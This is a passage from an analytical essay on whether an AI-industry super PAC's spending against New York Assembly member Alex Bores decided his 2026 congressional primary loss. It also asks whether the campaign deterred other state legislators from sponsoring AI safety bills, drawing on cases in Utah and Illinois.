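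When Axios asked Leading the Future about Bores's loss, Josh Vlasto did not celebrate and talked about the candidates the group would support in future. Calvin concluded from this that the group knew it was not responsible. This is weak evidence, because the group had little reason to celebrate a winner who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. NOTUS nevertheless counted the race among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

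### Lasher's own advantages

Lasher might have won without Think Big's help. Nadler, who had represented the area since 1992 and once employed Lasher, endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Michael Bloomberg, another former employer, endorsed him on 12 March, and Governor Hochul did so in late May.

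Hochul's endorsement was an asset to Lasher. In the February Public Policy Polling survey, 65% of likely primary voters approved of her performance, as did 74% of those over 65, Bores's weakest age group. AARP's poll began the day after news of her endorsement, but no earlier poll covered the same age group, so the polls don't show how much of Lasher's lead came from it.

Nadler's endorsement had no obvious immediate effect. Two of the three polls later that month had Lasher at 6% and 11%. But endorsements often work slowly, through volunteers, local clubs and mailers that quote them, and Lasher had money to publicize his. In March, West Side Spirit cited a New York Times report that Bloomberg was ready to spend up to $5 million. A super PAC Bloomberg backed eventually spent $10 million promoting Lasher, more than Think Big spent attacking Bores.

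Geography also favored Lasher. In 2022, after redistricting put the Upper West Side and Upper East Side in one district, Nadler defeated Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's longtime representative. The West Side's candidate won again four years later, when Lasher, Nadler's protégé, defeated Bores, whom Maloney had endorsed.

Well-informed observers expected Lasher to do well before most of the advertising had run. Transformer noted in March that prediction markets had him far ahead, though no public poll did at the time. City & State reported that insiders considered Lasher and Bores the front-runners, even though the two were tied for last in the poll it was covering. Traders may have been allowing for the attack on Bores, since Leading the Future had already announced it, but their confidence in Lasher still suggests that his advantages were visible early.

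These advantages do least to explain Lasher's strength on the Upper East Side. People there were the most likely to know Bores already, so attack ads should have influenced them less than people who didn't know him. Bloomberg's and Hochul's support could explain Lasher's strength there. The ads could too, if Bores was less well known than observers assumed, despite having represented part of the neighborhood for years.

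### Did voters care about AI?

AARP asked older Democrats which issue mattered most to their vote. Threats to democracy came first at 49%, followed by the cost of living at 9% and jobs and the economy at 8%. AI was not among the choices. Only 3% had no answer, but people usually pick from the list they are given, so that figure is little evidence of how much AI mattered to them. Public Policy Polling did not ask about AI, nor did Hart in its March survey.

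National surveys that did include AI found that few people put it first. David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had gained more importance than any other but ranked 29th, Rogelberg reported. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), a survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts, found that 1% named AI as the top priority for Congress. The issue may have ranked higher in Manhattan, which is not a competitive district and whose voters had seen far more about AI than most Americans.

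Even voters who cared a lot about AI had little reason to choose Bores over a co-sponsor of his bill, so the result is a poor test of whether regulating AI wins votes. It is also weak evidence of how effective the attack was, because Think Big's later ads were mostly about Palantir, deportations and money. They tried to connect Bores with the Trump administration, a subject much closer to the worries AARP's respondents reported. The ads could therefore have changed many votes even if nobody in the district was thinking about AI, although AI investors paid for them.

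### How many votes would have had to change?

Bores would have won by one vote if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is about 5% of Lasher's voters and 2% of everyone who voted. If nobody had left Lasher, Bores would have needed 4,304 more votes, equal to 15% of the votes cast for the other candidates.

Hart's March poll gives a rough idea of whether an effect of this size is plausible. If 20% of the people who voted in June had heard mostly negative things about Bores, that would be about 21,600 people. The attacks would have decided the race if they had moved one in ten of them from Bores to Lasher. Many more people had probably heard the attacks by June, after Think Big had spent several million dollars more, in which case moving a smaller share of them would have been enough. Such an effect is easier to believe in a primary, where voters can't use party labels to choose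 between candidates. But it would have to be the net effect, after accounting for the influence of ads supporting Bores on the same people.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether Bores would have done better if Think Big's ads had never reached voters and everything else had stayed the same. He probably would have, given how his negative ratings compared with Lasher's, and two points is not a large effect for $8.2 million. The second is whether he would have done better if Leading the Future had never targeted him. Without that targeting, he would have missed out on much of the national coverage, many of the donations and most of the $17 million or more that groups spent to defend him. But he would have avoided the charge that AI companies were buying him the seat, and Bloomberg might have spent less on Lasher. It is far from clear that Bores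 would still have come within 4,303 votes of winning.

One election can't separate these effects because they all happened together, and there is no identical primary without the super PACs to compare it with. City & State (2026) noted that all the super PAC money in the race was aimed at Bores and Lasher, so the district also had no comparable candidate whom the money did not target.

Better data could narrow the range. Leading the Future paid for a poll in late October 2025, and if it covered this race, its results would show where Bores stood before the attack. Either side's tracking polls would show whether his ratings moved when particular ads appeared. Mail offers the best chance of a real answer, because a campaign can skip randomly chosen apartment buildings and then survey both the people who were sent the mail and those who weren't. This is much harder to do with television. Pollsters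 could also ask people who considered Bores and then voted for Lasher why they did so, though voters often misjudge what changed their minds.

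## Were other legislators deterred from sponsoring AI safety bills?

The campaign against Bores could have been a good investment for Leading the Future even if it hardly changed the result of his congressional race in Manhattan. Other state legislators were watching, and deterring enough of them from sponsoring AI safety bills would have been worth far more to the network than defeating one candidate.

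### What does a sponsor have to weigh?

A legislator's expected political loss from sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act is the chance of being targeted multiplied by the damage an attack would do after friendly spending had undone what it could. Suppose one sponsor in twenty is targeted and an attack lowers the chance of winning the next election by ten percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the chance of winning by half a point on average, which many politicians would accept for a law they believed in. If a legislator thinks the chance of an attack is one in two, the expected loss is five points, or two and a half if allies can undo half the damage.

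These numbers are invented, but they show why a group that wants to deter legislators needs publicity. Legislators act on the risk they perceive, and a single well-publicized attack can make sponsoring an AI safety bill seem riskier in every state at once.

Spending on this scale is more daunting for a state legislator than for a candidate for Congress. The $10 million that Bores said Leading the Future had pledged against him was between four and five times what he had raised by the end of 2025. It would be 100 times the budget of an Assembly member who planned to spend $100,000 on re-election. Think Big's first ad against Bores, which cost nearly $120,000, would exceed that budget by itself. State primaries can also be decided by very few votes. Bores won his first Assembly primary by fewer than 500, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*.

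Leading the Future attacked only Bores when he ran for Congress. Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill and was running for the same seat, yet Think Big did not attack him. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* noted that the network endorsed none of Bores's rivals, possibly because the strongest of them didn't share its views on regulation either. A legislator could conclude that co-sponsoring an AI bill is safe, but that writing one and then seeking higher office is risky. That would still help the industry, because every bill needs someone to lead it, and a legislator who takes on a difficult bill may well be one who hopes for higher office.

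### Signs of fear before the primary

The most direct testimony came from Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives who was running for the state Senate. She belongs to an informal group of about 20 legislators around the country who work on technology and discuss bill language and the industry's latest arguments. "A bunch of us are watching Alex's race for sure," she told Politico Magazine early in 2026. She called the situation "terrifying" and said, "We're all pretty nervous." But she said the pressure had made members of the group more eager to help each other, and she did not describe anyone dropping a bill.

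Before the New York primary, leading Democratic consultants told candidates for Congress not to antagonize the pro-AI groups, according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. People close to four campaigns confirmed this. Alex Jacquez, the head of policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, said he saw "a chilling effect" on campaigns. He thought candidates had little to gain by risking $20 million in hostile spending, so many would find it "easier to say nothing". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who was raising money for Democrats around the country, agreed that AI money was having an effect, though he was describing corporate money's effect on politics in general.

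This partly supports a stronger claim that Bores made a week before the vote. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) wrote that the Democratic leadership had already told candidates in competitive races "to steer clear of talking about AI". He did not say which leaders had done this or when. Consultants often work closely with party leaders, but their advice is not an instruction from the leadership, and nobody else has confirmed that the leadership gave one.

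The Financial Times also found that, apart from Bores, only a handful of Democrats had put AI at the center of their campaigns, naming Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Scott Wiener in California. Fear of the super PAC could explain why the others kept quiet, especially since the party's private polling showed broad support for tougher rules. But candidates also talk about whatever voters care about most, and in national surveys very few voters ranked AI first. Many candidates would probably have said little about AI even without the super PAC.

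Both the advice and the silence concern what candidates for Congress say in a campaign. A state legislator choosing which bills to sponsor has a smaller audience and usually a safer seat. No legislator has said publicly that they gave up an AI safety bill because of Leading the Future, but few politicians would want to admit it, so this is weaker evidence against deterrence than it may seem.

### A Utah bill that the White House stopped

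The clearest case of outside pressure stopping an AI safety bill in 2026 involved the White House, not a super PAC. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored HB 286, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. A House committee supported it unanimously, News From The States reported. On 12 February the White House sent the Republican leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without suggesting any changes.

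House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for setting it aside, and the House never took a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Melissa McKay, policy director of a Utah child safety group, told reporters that the memo had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). A narrower bill on companion chatbots kept advancing in the same session.

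Similarly, the Florida Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the bill never reached the House floor. In both states, legislative leaders stopped the bills even though the sponsors continued to support them. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told Bloomberg Government that Republicans would keep pushing AI rules and that the question was whether people at the "choke points" would "get intimidated" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*).

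His remark raises a possibility that most discussion of the Bores campaign leaves out. A super PAC could stop a bill by frightening the speaker or majority leader who decides what reaches a vote, even if it doesn't deter every possible sponsor. Leading the Future endorsed Republican legislative candidates in both Utah and Florida, so it had some standing with the party there. But there is no evidence that it contributed to either bill's failure, and the White House's memo is enough to explain the failure in Utah.

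The memo also provoked open opposition. On 3 March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease federal pressure on Utah and other states with AI bills, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They publicly disagreed with a president of their own party, who could damage most Republican careers more than Leading the Future could.

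Fiefia wasn't discouraged either. He ran for the state Senate on a pledge to tackle AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026), and he campaigned against the money that AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" were putting into elections. He won his primary on 23 June, the day Bores lost, and told Axios that the issues and his focus wouldn't change even if he moved to the Senate.

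Fiefia's victory shows that a legislator can defy the White House on AI and still win a Republican primary. It is weaker evidence that a legislator can survive an attack like the one on Bores. Nobody has documented an AI super PAC spending millions on ads against Fiefia, and a state Senate primary in the suburbs of Salt Lake City is very different from a race for an open seat in Manhattan.

### Illinois passes a stronger law

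The best evidence that the campaign did not stop other legislators from sponsoring AI safety bills comes from Illinois. In late May, while Think Big was still advertising against Bores, the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill sponsored by Democrats Mary Edly-Allen in the Senate and Daniel Didech in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, 13 days after Bores lost.

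The Illinois sponsors had borrowed heavily from the law that made Bores a target. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as modeled in large part on California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Capitol News Illinois described the bill's deadlines for reporting incidents and its threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Both match New York's final law.

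Illinois then became the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, and it also protects employees who report safety concerns. Bores and Gounardes had removed both provisions from their own bill in June 2025. Edly-Allen and Didech included the audits in the Illinois bill, which suggests that the attack on Bores had not taught legislators to keep their bills mild.

Passing the bill was less risky than it might appear, though. Two of the industry's largest companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed it, which gave legislators less to fear from the industry. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that the company was the first AI lab to support the bill. Illinois had also held its primaries by then, so any super PAC that wanted to punish a Democrat in a safe seat would have had to wait nearly two years.

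The American Innovators Network, which had lobbied against the RAISE Act, also opposed Illinois's SB 315. Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, expressed support for SB 315, but only after it had passed, Transformer reported in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. In the same weeks, the Leading the Future network was spending millions of dollars against Bores, whose RAISE Act was milder than the Illinois law. The network may have changed its mind about state laws, or it may have seen no point in fighting a unanimous vote. Either way, a legislator in another state could reasonably conclude that passing a strong bill does not automatically lead to a campaign against its sponsor.

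New York, California and Illinois, three of the four states where Leading the Future said it would start, have since enacted frontier AI laws. The California and New York bills are a poor test of deterrence because they were well advanced when the network launched. The Illinois legislature, however, voted after six months of public threats and advertising.

### What happened to the other RAISE Act sponsors?

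In New York, the industry's campaign did not visibly reduce support for the law. Days after Think Big began showing its ad about Palantir, the state Senate passed the amending bill that completed Hochul's deal, by the same margin as the original bill. Senators took little risk, because the amending bill weakened the original text and the largest AI companies had accepted it, so the vote tested their support less than a new, tougher bill would have.

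Gounardes did not become more cautious in public. He told Politico Magazine that technology lobbyists "will lie through their teeth" to persuade legislators that the best policy is no regulation. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and supports a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores did not support.

There are no reports of an industry super PAC attacking Gounardes, or any of Bores's co-sponsors in the Assembly, in a state race. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported in August that Leading the Future had endorsed 18 state legislative candidates, all Republicans, in eight states. New York was not one of them, nor was it among the eight states that had received most of the $20 million or more that AI interests had put into state-level races, according to The Tech Oversight Project. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Financial Times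 had earlier listed New York among the places where pro-AI groups planned to spend on state and local contests. The plan it described was to support friendly candidates, which can still threaten a sponsor if one of those candidates is running against them.

Most of the state-level money came from Meta and Google. Meta's super PACs were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates in states including California, Illinois and Texas, and Meta and Google jointly funded a $10 million super PAC for California legislative races. For a state legislator who doesn't plan to run for Congress, these groups may be a more realistic worry than Leading the Future. Their early results were not frightening, since only one of the four state-level candidates supported by a Meta-funded group won in the Illinois primaries.

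### Leading the Future after the primary

Leading the Future did not hold Bores up as an example to other legislators on election night. Its statement did not mention him and instead highlighted the group's support for guardrails on AI, according to Politico. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run the same kind of negative campaign against another candidate.

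The cryptocurrency industry had reacted differently in 2024. After Senator Sherrod Brown lost in Ohio, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase and a major donor to Fairshake, wrote that Washington had learned that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". A threat works better when those who made it take credit for carrying it out, so Leading the Future's silence suggests that it either did not think the Bores race would frighten anyone or no longer wanted a reputation for frightening people.

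The anonymous account came from one person, but the group's later conduct is consistent with it. Carson told Politico that Public First "would welcome another fight like Bores" and suggested Colorado, where Manny Rutinel was running for Congress on a promise to regulate AI. You Can Push Back had already spent money supporting Rutinel, but Leading the Future did not mount a comparable attack there or in any other race.

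The super PAC concentrated on supporting candidates rather than opposing them. In the week of the New York primary, it announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona. It spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican front-runner for governor of Florida. Donalds is an odd choice for a group that opposes state AI laws, because he has signaled support for DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, and Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. The super PAC is apparently willing to accept positions from a likely winner that it would have held against a state legislator.

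*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. That is only slightly more than Think Big had spent against Bores. Almost half of Leading the Future's spending, $4.8 million, went to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

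Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs in the midterms had gone to contested general election races. He suggested that the New York primary may have forced the industry to keep a lower profile. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI products that nobody had asked for.

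A super PAC that chooses safe seats can report many wins and befriend future members of Congress, but this does not scare opponents. In November, White wrote in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which had greatly diminished. Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning. His 2024 defeat had been the main precedent for what Leading the Future was trying to do, so his return also weakens the AI network's threat.

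The group finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

### Did the plan backfire?

The most surprising critic of the campaign was Dean Ball, a former Trump White House AI adviser who was about to become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He had no obvious reason to flatter Bores, and OpenAI's president was one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future's network. The day after the primary, Ball wrote on X that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. He thought Lasher's data center moratorium could do more harm to the industry than anything Bores wanted. But his point was mainly about who won the seat, and the campaign could still have deterred state legislators even if it helped a candidate who was worse for the industry.

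Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for his own network but a "strategic victory" for AI safety advocates, because the race had shown how much money they could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force", but that by the end politicians did not seem to fear it. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thought they were spinning an embarrassing loss.

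Kovacevich has a point, since Public First spent at least $13 million on Bores and would surely have called a victory proof that its approach worked. Carson's description also leaves out that the person who wrote the bill lost, which is what matters most to a nervous legislator. But some politicians would be encouraged that a little-known Assembly member came within about four percentage points of a seat in Congress, with more money spent supporting him than opposing him.

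Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, had argued similarly the day before the vote that "the crypto playbook doesn't work for AI". Bores explained why in his interview with Politico Magazine, saying that most people never think about cryptocurrency but everybody is thinking about AI. A politician who drops an obscure issue to avoid trouble loses no support from voters. If voters care about AI, a politician who keeps quiet about it does lose support, and the super PAC has to make speaking up even more damaging. Polls from the first half of 2026 suggest that the loss of support from keeping quiet was still small, although it was growing.

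Within about a week of Bores's defeat, El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed rules much stricter than the RAISE Act. His plan included publicly chosen majorities on the boards of AI companies and a federal agency to evaluate models before release. In *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*, The New Republic asked him whether he feared retaliation, and he replied, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?" A super PAC tied to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee had already spent more than $2 million supporting one of his opponents, so another hostile group would have changed his situation less than that of a legislator who faced none.

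### Other reasons for legislators to be bolder

If legislators were more willing to regulate AI after June 2026, the outcome of the Bores race may have had little to do with it, because several other things changed in the same months.

When Leading the Future targeted Bores in November 2025, the Trump administration and the leading AI companies mostly agreed that the industry should have as few rules as possible. By late June the White House was taking more interest in regulating frontier models, Politico reported, and OpenAI had begun to support stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. A state legislator who sponsored a bill like SB 315 in mid-2026 was therefore no longer opposing the whole industry.

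Public anger over data centers also grew. On election day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. This made it safer to criticize AI companies, but not necessarily to sponsor a frontier safety bill. A politician could campaign against a data center without mentioning catastrophic risk, and voters are familiar with electricity prices and local land use but not with the testing of advanced models.

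Carson told NOTUS that his network wanted candidates to know they did not have to fear that "the Death Star" would appear and destroy them for engaging with AI policy. In July the network announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered friendly to AI safeguards.

If that money is what gives legislators confidence, Leading the Future remains a threat that its opponents are spending to offset, and the fear could return if their donors lost interest. Legislators can also count on this help more in a high-profile race for Congress. Bores was the best-known AI legislator in the country, and it is uncertain whether anyone would spend millions of dollars on the sponsor of a similar bill in Vermont. Public First Action says it "strongly supports" the work of state legislatures, but the large sums it has announced were for federal candidates.

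### Bills that nobody introduced

The strongest deterrence would leave no public record, because a legislator who read about the Bores race and decided to work on housing instead would not withdraw a bill, lose a vote or issue a statement. Counting the AI safety bills that were introduced doesn't show how many others legislators considered. Examples such as Fiefia, Edly-Allen and El-Sayed have the same weakness, because they are all people who went ahead.

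Deterrence could also show up in the wording of bills. A sponsor might raise a threshold or drop an audit requirement before showing a draft to anyone. Kovacevich thought the message of the attack on Bores was that politicians should not push AI rules without the industry's input. A legislator who heeded it would introduce a milder bill rather than none.

The 2026 record is also hard to interpret because state legislators had introduced most of that year's bills before the June primary, when they knew about the threat to Bores but not the result. The sessions that open in January 2027 will be the first that legislators plan knowing the result. Researchers could then compare sponsors of earlier AI bills who hope to run for Congress with those who don't. If the attack deterred legislators, the first group should have become more cautious than the second, because the only state legislator Leading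 the Future has attacked so far was running for Congress. A confidential survey asking legislators who work on technology which bills they had decided against, and why, would provide more direct evidence.
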